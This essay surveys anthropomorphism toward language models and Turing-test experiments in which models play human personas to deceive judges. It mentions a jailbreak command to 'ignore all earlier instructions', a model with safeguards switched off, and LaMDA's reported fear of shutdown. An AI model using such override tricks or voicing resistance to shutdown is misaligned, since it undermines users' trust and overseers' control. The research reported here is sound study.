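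The secretary's request is weak evidence of a delusion. Nobody recorded what she thought ELIZA understood, and someone typing about her private life might well want her employer to stop reading over her shoulder, whatever she believes about the computer.

According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as a tool for studying how people interpret machines. In a 1962 article about a program that played a board game, he had suggested measuring the success of such programs by the percentage of observers they fooled, multiplied by the time the observers took to catch on. He proposed making ELIZA gradually worse to find the point at which people stopped believing in it, and asked how much their belief depended on what the experimenter told them at the start. Shrager found that Weizenbaum never carried out this research.

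The "ELIZA effect" became famous through anecdotes. Douglas Hofstadter later defined it as reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols produced by computers. Speakers at a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper still used ELIZA to illustrate it. Communications of the ACM quotes the computer scientist Wendy Hall as saying that Turing overestimated human intelligence, "because it's incredibly easy to fool people". Controlled experiments, most of which did not involve ELIZA, provide better evidence for her view.

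### Why people see minds in things

In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a box with a flap that opens and shuts. They asked one group of 34 people simply to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. Most told a story about people, often with the big triangle bullying the other two shapes. The shapes had no faces and said nothing, so their movement alone was enough to suggest motives.

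People can behave socially toward a computer even when they don't believe it has a mind. In one of the experiments described in Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's *The Media Equation* (1996), people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave it higher marks when they entered their ratings on that computer than when they used a different one, much as people are kinder about a colleague's work to the colleague's face. The participants were used to computers and denied that they would be polite to one.

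A judge may therefore behave as if a system has a mind while sincerely denying that it has one. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review that found users ascribed beliefs and intentions to artificial agents even while acknowledging that the agents had none, especially when the agents used language and responded to what the users did. Reminding judges that they are talking to a machine is unlikely to be enough to prevent this.

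Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a general explanation in 2007. They argued that three things determine how strongly someone anthropomorphises:

- *Knowledge about humans.* People know what it is like to be human far better than they know how anything else works, so they use themselves and other people as a template. They rely on it less when they have a good alternative explanation.
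- *The wish to predict.* Treating a thing as if it had intentions is a quick way to make sense of it, so people do this more when it behaves unpredictably and they need to deal with it.
- *The wish for company.* People who lack human contact look for it elsewhere.

Later experiments by the same researchers supported the last two factors. People were more likely to say a gadget had a mind of its own if its description made it sound unpredictable, and lonely people attributed more human qualities to gadgets than others did.

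All three factors make people more likely to over-attribute minds to language models. The models' output resembles the human writing they learned from, few users can explain that output without assuming a mind, the same question can get different answers, and a chatbot is always available to talk. But a hired judge with a list of questions has less need of company than someone chatting alone, so the strength of the effect in everyday use may not predict its strength in a well-run test.

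### What people attribute to language models

For *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 American adults about ChatGPT. According to the University of Waterloo's summary, two-thirds of them thought such tools had some degree of consciousness. People who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it, but we can't tell from a survey whether using it changed their minds or whether people who already thought it was conscious used it more.

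The share of people who attribute consciousness to ChatGPT depends heavily on the rating scale. For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults in the summer of 2024 to rate ChatGPT from 1 (clearly does not have conscious experiences) to 100 (clearly does). The study counted any rating of 2 or more as attributing some possibility of consciousness, and 57 per cent of participants met that threshold. But the median rating was only 6, so many of them were declining to rule consciousness out rather than expressing a belief in it.

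Participants in the 2025 study also rated ChatGPT on twenty more specific capacities. Those related to intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, averaged 59 out of 100, while those related to experience, such as fear and happiness, averaged 12. So people readily treated ChatGPT as intelligent but denied that it felt much. The survey can't show whether 59 is too high, because nobody knows the correct rating for a capacity such as planning.

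The same people then chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer, and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier human participants and was right 62 per cent of the time, about as often as the people receiving it. When the advice differed from their answer, they switched 58 per cent of the time. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took the advice more often, while those who rated it higher on experience took it slightly less often.

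Beliefs about intelligence and beliefs about feeling had different effects, which is the important result for testers. Judges might trust a chatbot too much even if they are certain that it feels nothing, and thinking it might be conscious won't necessarily make them overrate its answers. The switching itself doesn't prove that people trusted ChatGPT too much. When two equally accurate sources disagree on a question with two possible answers, each is right about half the time, so switching doesn't change accuracy on average. The participants' accuracy was almost exactly the same at the end as at the start.

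Some features of a model's replies make people see more of a mind in it. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites research in which an emotional tone, references to a personal past and phrases such as "I might be wrong" raised people's ratings of consciousness. According to *AI models as consciousness attributors*, an earlier survey found that self-reflection and emotion mattered more than apparent knowledge, and that the same cue could raise one person's rating and lower another's. Developers can easily train a model to produce any of these phrases, and testers should want a model to say "I might be wrong" only when it may actually be wrong.

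### How the impression builds over a conversation

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models behave in ways that invite anthropomorphism. It covered 14 behaviours, including claims to have a body or a personal history, expressions of feeling, and attempts to build a relationship with the user. Another language model played the user and held 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models from 2024. Three more models labelled the replies for every behaviour except first-person pronoun use, which a program counted.

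All four models behaved similarly. Validating the user's feelings and using first-person pronouns were the only behaviours that appeared in more than half of each model's messages. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn. After showing one of these behaviours, a model was more likely to show another in its next reply. A test that asks a single question would therefore miss much of what shapes a judge's impression.

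Ibrahim and colleagues then asked 1,101 people to talk for ten to twenty minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both versions used the same underlying model, but one was instructed to show many of the 14 behaviours and the other to show few. On average, people rated the first 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25.

This is good evidence that style affects how human a system seems, because the experimenters changed the instructions but kept the same model. It does not show that the participants were mistaken, since the version told to behave in a more human way did so, and they noticed. To find out whether the style also misleads people about ability, an experimenter would have to ask them how well each version could do some task, then test both versions on it.

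### Fluent language and good thinking

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), by Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, describes an error in judging ability. When people hear someone speak well, they infer that the speaker thinks well. This inference usually works with humans, who rarely produce pages of clear and relevant prose about a subject they can't reason about at all.

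Mahowald and colleagues distinguished formal from functional linguistic competence. *Formal linguistic competence* is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are" and not "is". *Functional linguistic competence* is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation, and working out what other people know and want. A sentence that follows all the formal rules can still describe a plan that has no chance of working.

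Mahowald and colleagues supported the distinction between formal and functional competence with evidence from the human brain. The regions that process language respond strongly when people read or listen and hardly at all when they do arithmetic or solve logic puzzles. Some people who have lost almost all their language after a stroke can still do sums and play chess. Mahowald and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time had largely mastered formal competence, but that their functional competence was patchy.

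The brain evidence shows that people can have one of the two skills without the other. It doesn't show the same for language models, which have no separate language regions and learn everything from the same training. Models have also become much better at reasoning since the paper appeared. But fluency still isn't good evidence of reasoning, because models wrote fluently before they could reason reliably, and a judge who relied on fluency would have rated the earlier and later models similarly.

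Mahowald and colleagues also warned against the reverse mistake of concluding from a model's bad reasoning that it hasn't really learned the language. Both mistakes treat skill in one area, language or reasoning, as a measure of skill in the other.

### From one success to the next

Someone who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly compare two decimals. People make the same inference about language models, and it is often wrong. In 2024, for example, users found that several leading models that could do much harder mathematics would answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9.

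Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this kind of inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed people how a respondent had answered one question and asked whether the respondent would get another right. They collected about 19,000 of these judgements across 79 tasks from two standard sets of test questions. People generalised consistently enough that a program could learn to predict which successes would raise their confidence about which other questions.

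The researchers then worked out how well models would do if people used them only for questions they expected the models to answer correctly. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones. People who saw the stronger model succeed became confident that it could answer other questions, including some that it got wrong, whereas they had little reason to trust a weaker model.

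In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux looked more directly at task difficulty. Their participants treated an AI system's success on a task that people find hard, or its failure on one that people find easy, as highly informative about its overall performance. That would be sensible if the same tasks were hard for people and AI. When they aren't, people can wrongly conclude from the success that the system performs well overall, or from the failure that it performs badly.

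These results matter even for tests that use no human judge. An answer key can show that a model got 90 per cent of a set of physics problems right, but a person still has to decide what the score implies about its ability to do chemistry or run a laboratory. If that person reasons as they would about a student, they make the same mistake in interpreting the score that a human judge could make in assigning it. Testing the model on those other tasks avoids the problem.

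### Does expertise protect?

In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient. He had been talking to it for work, and its remarks about its feelings and its fear of being turned off persuaded him. Google rejected the claim and later fired him. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* treats the case as evidence that people with technical expertise can also mistake a model's fluent talk about itself for consciousness.

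In the conversation he published, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed that it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA agreed. When a *Washington Post* reporter asked whether it thought of itself as a person, LaMDA said no. Lemoine explained that she had never treated it like a person, so it had acted like the robot she wanted. His explanation applies equally to the answers LaMDA gave him, since he had addressed it as sentient.

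One engineer's case can't establish how common the error is among experts, and most of his colleagues disagreed with him. His case shows only that people who know how a system works can still make the error, as the case of Weizenbaum's secretary had already suggested.

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) is a more difficult case. In it, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who had early access to GPT-4, reported that the model could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete version of a generally intelligent system. They based this on its performance on unusual tasks rather than its charm in conversation. They invented the tasks so that memorised answers would help less. One was to draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for technical diagrams. To check whether the model could identify the parts of its drawing, they deleted the horn from the code and asked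 it to put the horn back. They also reported failures in arithmetic and planning.

Critics objected mainly to the method. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the paper a public relations pitch presented as research, and pointed out that the paper itself described its approach as subjective and informal. The same people chose the tasks, ran them and decided what counted as impressive. Outsiders couldn't repeat the work because they didn't have that version of the model. Expert readers could see that GPT-4 had done some remarkable things, but they couldn't tell how often it would do them or how many other systems would have passed.

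Bubeck and colleagues may well have been right that GPT-4 had unusually broad abilities. But their expertise mostly helped them think of better questions, and it didn't give them a score that someone less impressed would have had to accept.

### Remedies

An old remedy is to keep the answer from the person who asks the question. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer and hardly ever right otherwise, because he was responding to tiny movements of the questioner's head. A language model can similarly respond to cues in leading questions. Fixing the wording in advance would have prevented Lemoine's leading questions.

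*Blind scoring* hides from the judges which system or person produced each answer. This removes the influence of a famous name and any prejudice against machines, but not the influence of style. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In 2024 its organisers adjusted the votes statistically for the length and formatting of the answers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then fell in the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Long and neatly formatted answers had swayed voters even though they didn't know which model wrote them.

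*Criteria fixed in advance* let the judge report something other than a general impression. A good criterion, suggested by Weizenbaum, is whether a system can draw valid conclusions from what it hears. If a man says he is unmarried and later mentions his wife, the system should infer that he is widowed, divorced or confused. A tester can write down the acceptable inferences before the conversation and then check for them, a test ELIZA would fail however sympathetic it sounded.

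Written criteria also prevent judges from raising the standard afterwards. Weizenbaum noticed that people who learn how a program works often stop considering it intelligent and see it as a curiosity. That reaction was fair to ELIZA, but if judges applied it as a general rule, every computer would fail, as every computer does under Vannacci's standard.

The examples that go with the criteria matter too. In pilot work, Ibrahim and colleagues found that their labelling models made fewer false positives when the instructions gave only examples of what didn't count as a behaviour, rather than examples of both what did and what didn't. Human judges might respond differently, but a tester could easily check.

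Using a simple program as a control directly measures how often judges see intelligence that isn't there. Researchers have used ELIZA this way in Turing tests with language models. Suppose judges credit ELIZA with general intelligence in 20 per cent of conversations. Even if they always passed a truly general system, they would be only five times as likely to pass it as to pass ELIZA. By Bayes' rule, a pass could then raise a 10 per cent probability of generality to at most about 36 per cent. A language model that only imitates would presumably convince judges more often than ELIZA does, so the real figure would be lower.

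A control closer to the system under test would be the same model with a different style. Testers could take the two versions of Gemini that Ibrahim and colleagues used, have both present the same correct and incorrect solutions, and ask judges to rate each version's ability. Any difference in the ratings would measure the effect of style alone.

### When attribution is warranted

Some philosophers think people may be right to attribute mental states to language models. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* sets out a simple argument for this. A user can often predict what ChatGPT will say by assuming it is a helpful assistant with beliefs and goals. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this way of predicting people works so well because people really have beliefs and desires. If it also works for ChatGPT, perhaps ChatGPT has something like beliefs and desires too.

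The mimicry argument applies here too, because developers trained ChatGPT to talk like a helpful assistant. A theatregoer can predict much of what the actor playing Hamlet will say by assuming he has Hamlet's beliefs, but the actor doesn't think his uncle killed his father. A user has better reason to assume that a model knows algebra if it keeps solving new problems, whether or not "knows" is quite the right word.

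Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, also took a practical view of understanding, arguing that how much is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation and that neither people nor machines ever understand anything absolutely. On this view, ELIZA's users mistakenly credited it with more understanding than therapy requires, when it had barely enough to keep the conversation going.

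Consciousness is different because there is no record of successes to check. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* argues that psychological biases can lead people to overestimate the chances of conscious AI. *AI and Consciousness* replies to those who think conscious AI is plainly impossible in the near future by pointing out that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two colleagues argued in 2017 that self-driving cars could be conscious with a few modest changes. A biased belief can still be true, so we can't tell from a survey alone how many of the people who think ChatGPT is conscious are wrong.

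Testers can check whether people overestimate a system's ability. They can ask judges to predict which tasks the system will complete, give it those tasks, and count the ones it fails that the judges predicted it would complete.

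## Have language models passed Turing's test, and what did the judges measure?

Judges in a Turing test only say which of their partners is human; they don't predict what a system can do. In online chats between strangers lasting five or fifteen minutes, recent language models with a suitable character to play are now judged human at least as often as people are. Judges almost always identified an older model as the machine in a laboratory test with no time limit. Researchers who analysed the judges' questions and reasons found that most judges looked for a human manner rather than ability, and that some took knowledge as a sign of a machine. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that a system seems human, but weak evidence that it is generally intelligent.

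### What counts as a pass

Experimenters disagree about the pass mark. Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often when a machine plays the game as when a man imitates a woman. Most recent experiments use a simpler standard: the judge must pick the machine as the human in 50 per cent of three-party games, the rate expected from guessing. Others have used 30 per cent, taken from Turing's forecast about five-minute games. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not a criterion.

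For decades no program came close to the stricter standards. The Loebner Prize, a contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, gave a bronze medal to each year's best chatbot. It also offered $25,000 for fooling half the judges in a three-party game and $100,000 for passing the Total Turing Test, but nobody won either prize. In 2014, the organisers of an event marking sixty years since Turing's death announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed, because about a third of the judges took it for human. They used Turing's forecast as the pass mark. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) add in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that the program played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more tolerant of its weak conversation.

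Several early tests of language models used a two-party game, in which the judge chats with one partner and says whether it is human. More than 1.5 million people played an online version, *Human or Not?*, in two-minute chats. They identified their partner correctly 68 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent of the time when it was a program. Two-party results are hard to interpret because a judge can give everyone the same verdict. Turing described such a game in 1952, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test*, he worried that judges would call every partner a machine to avoid the embarrassment of being wrong. Judges may also be somewhat too generous or too suspicious. In one study that Wellyanto and colleagues cite, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games with its best prompt, but it did not match real people, who passed in 66 per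 cent. The three-party game avoids the problem by making the judge choose between a person and a machine.

### The San Diego experiments

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported 1,023 games, each with a judge, a human and a machine. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in May 2026. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, half of them as the judge. The judge had five minutes to question the human and the machine in side-by-side chats, on a screen that looked like a messaging app. Each had the task of convincing the judge that it was the human. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

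Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two sets of instructions. The shorter set told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied the rules, some recent news and a few facts the human players would share. The longer set added a persona, which for the games on Prolific was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, doesn't know much about the world and doesn't try very hard to seem human. The model was to keep most replies under five words, leave out full stops and apostrophes, and use some slang. The software delayed each reply by roughly the time a person would need to read, think and type.

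The experimenters also included ELIZA, and the older GPT-4o with the shorter instructions, for comparison. The table gives each system's win rate.

| System | Online workers | Undergraduates | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 65% | 45% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 47% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42% | 28% | 36% |
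| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25% | 17% | 21% |

Any machine would reach a 50 per cent pass mark if the judges guessed at random, but ELIZA's low scores show that these judges weren't simply guessing. With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat its human rivals significantly more than half the time among both undergraduates and online workers. LLaMa did so only among the online workers and was roughly level with its human rivals among the undergraduates. Without the persona, both models clearly lost among the undergraduates, and their results among the online workers were too close to 50 per cent to be conclusive.

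A perfect imitation of a person would be judged human in half its games on average. GPT-4.5 was judged human in 73 per cent of its games. It can't have been more human than the real people, so the judges must have relied on misleading signs. They had expectations about how people and machines chat, and the persona matched their idea of a person better than many real people did.

UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that the published study includes a replication with fifteen-minute games. According to Temtsin and colleagues, the experimenters recruited 205 Prolific workers, who completed 396 games, and used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With a persona, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa won 56 per cent. LLaMa had won 65 per cent of its five-minute games against online workers, so the extra time may have helped the judges a little. GPT-5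 also did worse than GPT-4.5 had, but either the longer games or the change of model could explain that.

### What the judges were looking for

Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of the San Diego games, asking about a partner's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19 per cent they asked outright whether the partner was human. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only about 12 per cent, although Turing's sample questions included arithmetic and a chess problem. Judges most often explained their verdicts by mentioning style, such as a typing error, or how smoothly the conversation went, though some wrote only that they could tell.

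Judges were most accurate when they said something bizarre to see how the partner would react, or tried a "jailbreak", such as a command to ignore all earlier instructions, but these were not the most popular approaches. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. One of the most reliable reasons for picking a partner as the human was that it *didn't* know something. This reasoning will often be right, because language models know far more than most people, but it reverses Turing's test by making a machine more likely to lose if it answers a hard question correctly. Benjamin Bergen said in the university's announcement that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that this was not the kind of intelligence he thinks Turing had in mind.

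Some of ELIZA's 31 wins in 133 games were probably over-attribution, but many of the judges who chose it said it was too sarcastic or too rude to be AI. They expected a machine to behave like a helpful assistant, and a program from the 1960s didn't. ELIZA's win rate therefore includes both judges who saw a mind in it and judges who chose it only because it didn't resemble a modern chatbot.

ELIZA's wins, whatever their cause, limit what a single win can show about intelligence. If a generally intelligent system matched people and won half its games, it would win only about twice as often as ELIZA. By Bayes' rule, one win would then raise a 10 per cent probability that a system is generally intelligent to about 19 per cent. A long run of wins would distinguish the system from ELIZA, but not from a program that imitates people better than ELIZA does.

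The San Diego results suggest more directly that the game doesn't measure general ability. Neither GPT-4.5 without its persona nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA with either group of judges. Both models can write working programs and explain most of a university course, which ELIZA can't do, so any reasonable test of general ability would easily distinguish them from ELIZA.

The persona's effect supports the same conclusion. It doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing the model, partly by instructing it to show less knowledge. Jones and Bergen considered the objection that the credit belongs to whoever wrote the instructions, and called this "a distinction without a difference". They argued that developers could train a model to behave that way permanently, and that adapting easily to instructions is part of what makes these models flexible. That is a fair defence of the claim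 that the models passed. Playing a character consistently is a real ability that ELIZA lacks. But it is a narrow ability, and a judge who picks GPT-4.5 because it drops apostrophes has not tested whether it can do mathematics.

Jones and Bergen also argued that simple tricks can't fully explain a machine's success, because it has to seem more human than a real person in every game it wins. This argument is persuasive only if the real person did something that needed general intelligence, and most people don't in five minutes of chat about lectures and the weekend. The judge's choice between two equally undemanding conversations can therefore easily depend on punctuation. Jones and Bergen concluded that the Turing test is fundamentally a test of humanlikeness, and that intelligence alone is no longer enough to pass it.

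### The Canterbury experiment

Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They asked 37 judges to question a person and GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, and 36 of the judges identified them correctly. In another 37 games, with a man imitating a woman, only 16 judges were right. (One sentence of the paper swaps these two results, but its abstract and statistics support the figures given here.) The model failed badly by Turing's comparison, because it fooled only one judge while the men fooled 21.

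The experimenters tried to follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible, so they set no time limit, because his rules didn't include one. Each participant played only once. The judge practised with a dummy chatbot beforehand, sat in a separate room from the human contestant, and used one laptop for each conversation. At the end, the judge labelled one laptop "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN". Turing had said in 1952 that judges should not be experts on machines, so the experimenters excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments. Judges took an average of about 14 minutes to decide between a computer and a human, and about 24 minutes to decide between a man and a woman.

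The game between a man and a woman takes a lot of extra work, and here it didn't change the verdict. Sixteen correct answers out of 37 is statistically no different from guessing, so the model would have failed the 50 per cent standard just as clearly. The comparison is still fairer to the machine in principle, because a machine in the Turing test has to deceive the judge while its human rival only has to be honest. The man pretending to be a woman also has to deceive the judge, so his results show how well people do at that task.

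### A Finnish test with no time limit

Judges in Finland also had no time limit, and they did no better than chance. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Thirty-six people completed the game online, each both judging and answering. A judge sent a question to a person and to the model, saw both answers at the same time, guessed which was human and explained why. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict. Games took 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

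ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own instructions after Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to it and asked for a prompt that would make a language model believable. The prompt described a Finn between 18 and 35 who should seem ordinary, not intelligent or helpful, and who could forget details, dodge questions and make the occasional joke. Bergen had said that the San Diego models could appear human but were less able to work out what that would take. ChatGPT 5.2 did work it out when asked, which weakens the suspicion that a human prompt writer is always responsible when a model seems human.

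Language misled the Finnish judges more than anything else. In 23 of the 178 rounds, they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. They were right in 2 of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. One judge asked both partners what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. One partner gave relaxed, general advice about not caring what others think, and the other recommended taking up exercise early and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge ignored the content and chose the first partner as the human because of a missing comma and a slang word. Judges did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models or asked about personal memories and tastes.

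This "pass" rests on only 36 games, so the result is compatible with judges who are right about two thirds of the time. The software also told the model roughly how long the human's answer was, which removed a clue that judges might otherwise have used.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in several ways at once. The table includes only the strongest model with a persona from each of the San Diego studies.

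| Experiment | Model | Character | Time limit | Judges who picked the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | GPT-4.5 | Introverted 19-year-old | 5 minutes | 27% |
| San Diego replication | GPT-5 | Persona prompt | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Canterbury | GPT-4-Turbo | Student, formal language | None | 97% |
| Finland | ChatGPT 5.2 | Written by the model | None | 47%, with 8% undecided |

GPT-4-Turbo is the oldest model in the table, and older models generally do badly in three-party games. Temtsin and colleagues describe another small experiment in which judges detected ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten. But age can't fully explain the result. The San Diego judges picked GPT-4o, a slightly later model from the same family, as the human in 21 per cent of games, and they picked ELIZA in 23 per cent. At those rates GPT-4-Turbo should have fooled about eight of the 37 Canterbury judges, and the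 chance that it would fool no more than one is less than 1 in 500. Either the Canterbury judges were much better at detecting a machine or the model's human persona was much less convincing.

The Canterbury prompt was probably worse than Jones and Bergen's. It asked for a student who makes frequent grammatical errors but answers "in formal language", which is an odd combination. It also told the model to wait before replying, which a model can't do by writing text. Unless the chat software added its own delay, the speed of the replies may have revealed that they came from a model. Jones and Bergen chose their persona after trying five prompts and seven models. That persona raised GPT-4.5's result by 37 percentage points, so a poor prompt could account for much of the gap.

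The Canterbury judges each played one game in a quiet room after a training session. The San Diego online workers each judged four games, wherever they were, and were paid the same whether or not they were right. Shared background may also have mattered. The San Diego undergraduates detected each of the six systems more often than the online workers did, and they could ask their partners about campus life. Everyone in the Canterbury experiment came from one university, so the judges there had the same advantage.

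*Time.* Only four of the Canterbury games ended within five minutes, and Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short limits may explain why models passed earlier tests. But in their own data, the length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right. This is weak evidence against an effect, because judges stopped when they felt ready and only one misidentified the computer. The other experiments are more informative. The San Diego replication gave judges about as long as the average Canterbury game took, and the models still fooled most of them. The Finnish judges took even longer and did no better than chance. More time may help, but it can't be the main reason for Canterbury's 97 per cent.

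Nobody has yet tested a recent model with a good persona in Canterbury's laboratory, so the effects of the four factors still can't be separated. Temtsin and colleagues have shown that GPT-4-Turbo fails with their prompt. They go too far when they conclude from this that the claims about other models are premature, because the models that passed are newer and had better instructions.

### Watching a conversation and taking part in one

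Judges do much worse when they can't ask questions. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 trials in which 1,916 people and a smaller number of AI judges tried to tell human answers from machine ones. The answers came from six tasks, including captioning pictures, word association and conversation. In nearly all the trials, the judge saw a finished answer and said whether a person or a machine had produced it. Judges of the conversations recognised the human speakers 66 per cent of the time, but mistook the machines for humans 53 per cent of the time.

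Zhang and colleagues then built a live game in which judges put their own questions to a person and to GPT-3.5, and the judges were right every time. Their questions helped, but the model's answers to personal or unsafe questions also tended to state that it was an AI program. In a second live experiment, the researchers used a LLaMA model with its safeguards turned off. Judges then made mistakes, though fewer as the conversations got longer, so GPT-3.5's training to disclose that it was an AI had contributed to the perfect score in the first game.

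The same study found little connection between doing a task well and passing for human at it. One captioning model, GIT, scored higher than another, BLIP, on standard measures of caption quality, but judges more often mistook BLIP's captions for a person's. In conversation, the early chatbot Blenderbot imitated people slightly better than ChatGPT-3.5 did.

Machines can be better than people at detecting machine-written text. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on captions labelled as human or machine. It recognised 83 per cent of the machine captions without seeing the pictures, while people who saw them recognised 46 per cent. The classifier had presumably picked up small regularities of wording that readers don't notice. In the conversation task, it did poorly on programs that were missing from its training examples. Chatbots not trained for detection can be very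 bad at it. Inc. Russia reports an experiment in which seven chatbots, each allowed up to ten questions, detected a machine in only 3 of 98 trials. They never detected one that was playing a detailed character, a 21-year-old runner with a jazz trumpet.

A good detector of machine-written text would protect people from fraud, but it would not improve a test of intelligence, because it would reject any caption with wording typical of a machine, however good the caption was.

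### Do the proposed repairs help?

Researchers have suggested many ways to make the imitation game harder. A harder game tests intelligence better only if systems fail it because they lack ability, but most of the suggestions make them fail for being unlike people.

The clearest case is *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), in which the cognitive scientist Robert French described questions that draw on associations people pick up by living a human life. A judge might first survey ordinary people, asking them to rate "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the surname of a glamorous film star. The judge would then ask both players the same questions and see whose ratings came closer to the survey's. French meant this as a criticism of the test. He imagined islanders whose only flying animals are seagulls, and who count something as flying only if they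 can't tell it from a seagull on radar. An aeroplane would fail their test, just as he thought any nonhuman intelligence would fail Turing's.

Language models have learned many human associations from text, so French's questions may be less of an obstacle than he expected. In Zhang and colleagues' word-association task, judges recognised only 47 per cent of the machines' answers. Trained classifiers did far better, and French's survey would work more like a classifier because it compares a player's answers with a measured human pattern. The survey would make humanlikeness harder to fake, but as a test of intelligence it would mainly add false negatives. It would arguably also break Turing's rules, which disallow tricky questions according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

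Expert judges help only if they have the right expertise. Zhang and colleagues found that 33 AI experts recognised machine answers more often than other people did, but were no better at recognising human ones. Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for judges who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often. Even when judges can recognise a model by its usual phrases, this doesn't show them what it can do. Judges from a particular community have a similar limitation. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test with rock climbers, in which a model handled the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear. That failure showed a lack of climbing experience rather than a lack of intelligence. A chemist would learn more about a model's intelligence by asking it for a plan to synthesise an unfamiliar compound, even if the answer was obviously written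 by a machine.

In Wellyanto and colleagues' Personal Imitation Game, the judge knows the target and tries to tell the target from an impersonator. They gave a language model ten years of messages from one of the researchers and had it play against the researcher and against the researcher's friends. Judges chose the model over a friend doing an impression in 7 games out of 10, and chose the real researcher over the model in 13 out of 20. These samples are too small to rule out chance. A larger sample would still not measure general intelligence, because an intelligent person can do a poor impression of a friend.

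The most ambitious proposal removes people from the test. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) defines a version for any two systems that can exchange messages. Half the time, system B questions another copy of itself, and half the time it questions system A pretending to be B. If *p* is the probability that B correctly says which it is talking to, A passes when *p* ≤ ½ + ε, where ε is a small margin. Each system gets a score that averages how often it fools the others and how often it judges correctly.

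Nine language models played 2,160 of these games, and their scores ranked them in much the same order as standard benchmarks do. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored highest, and the small model Ministral 8B scored lowest. These scores are more closely linked to ability than scores from the human-judged tests have been. Style alone doesn't explain this, since most of the results the researchers checked stayed the same when they told the judging models to ignore style and questions of identity.

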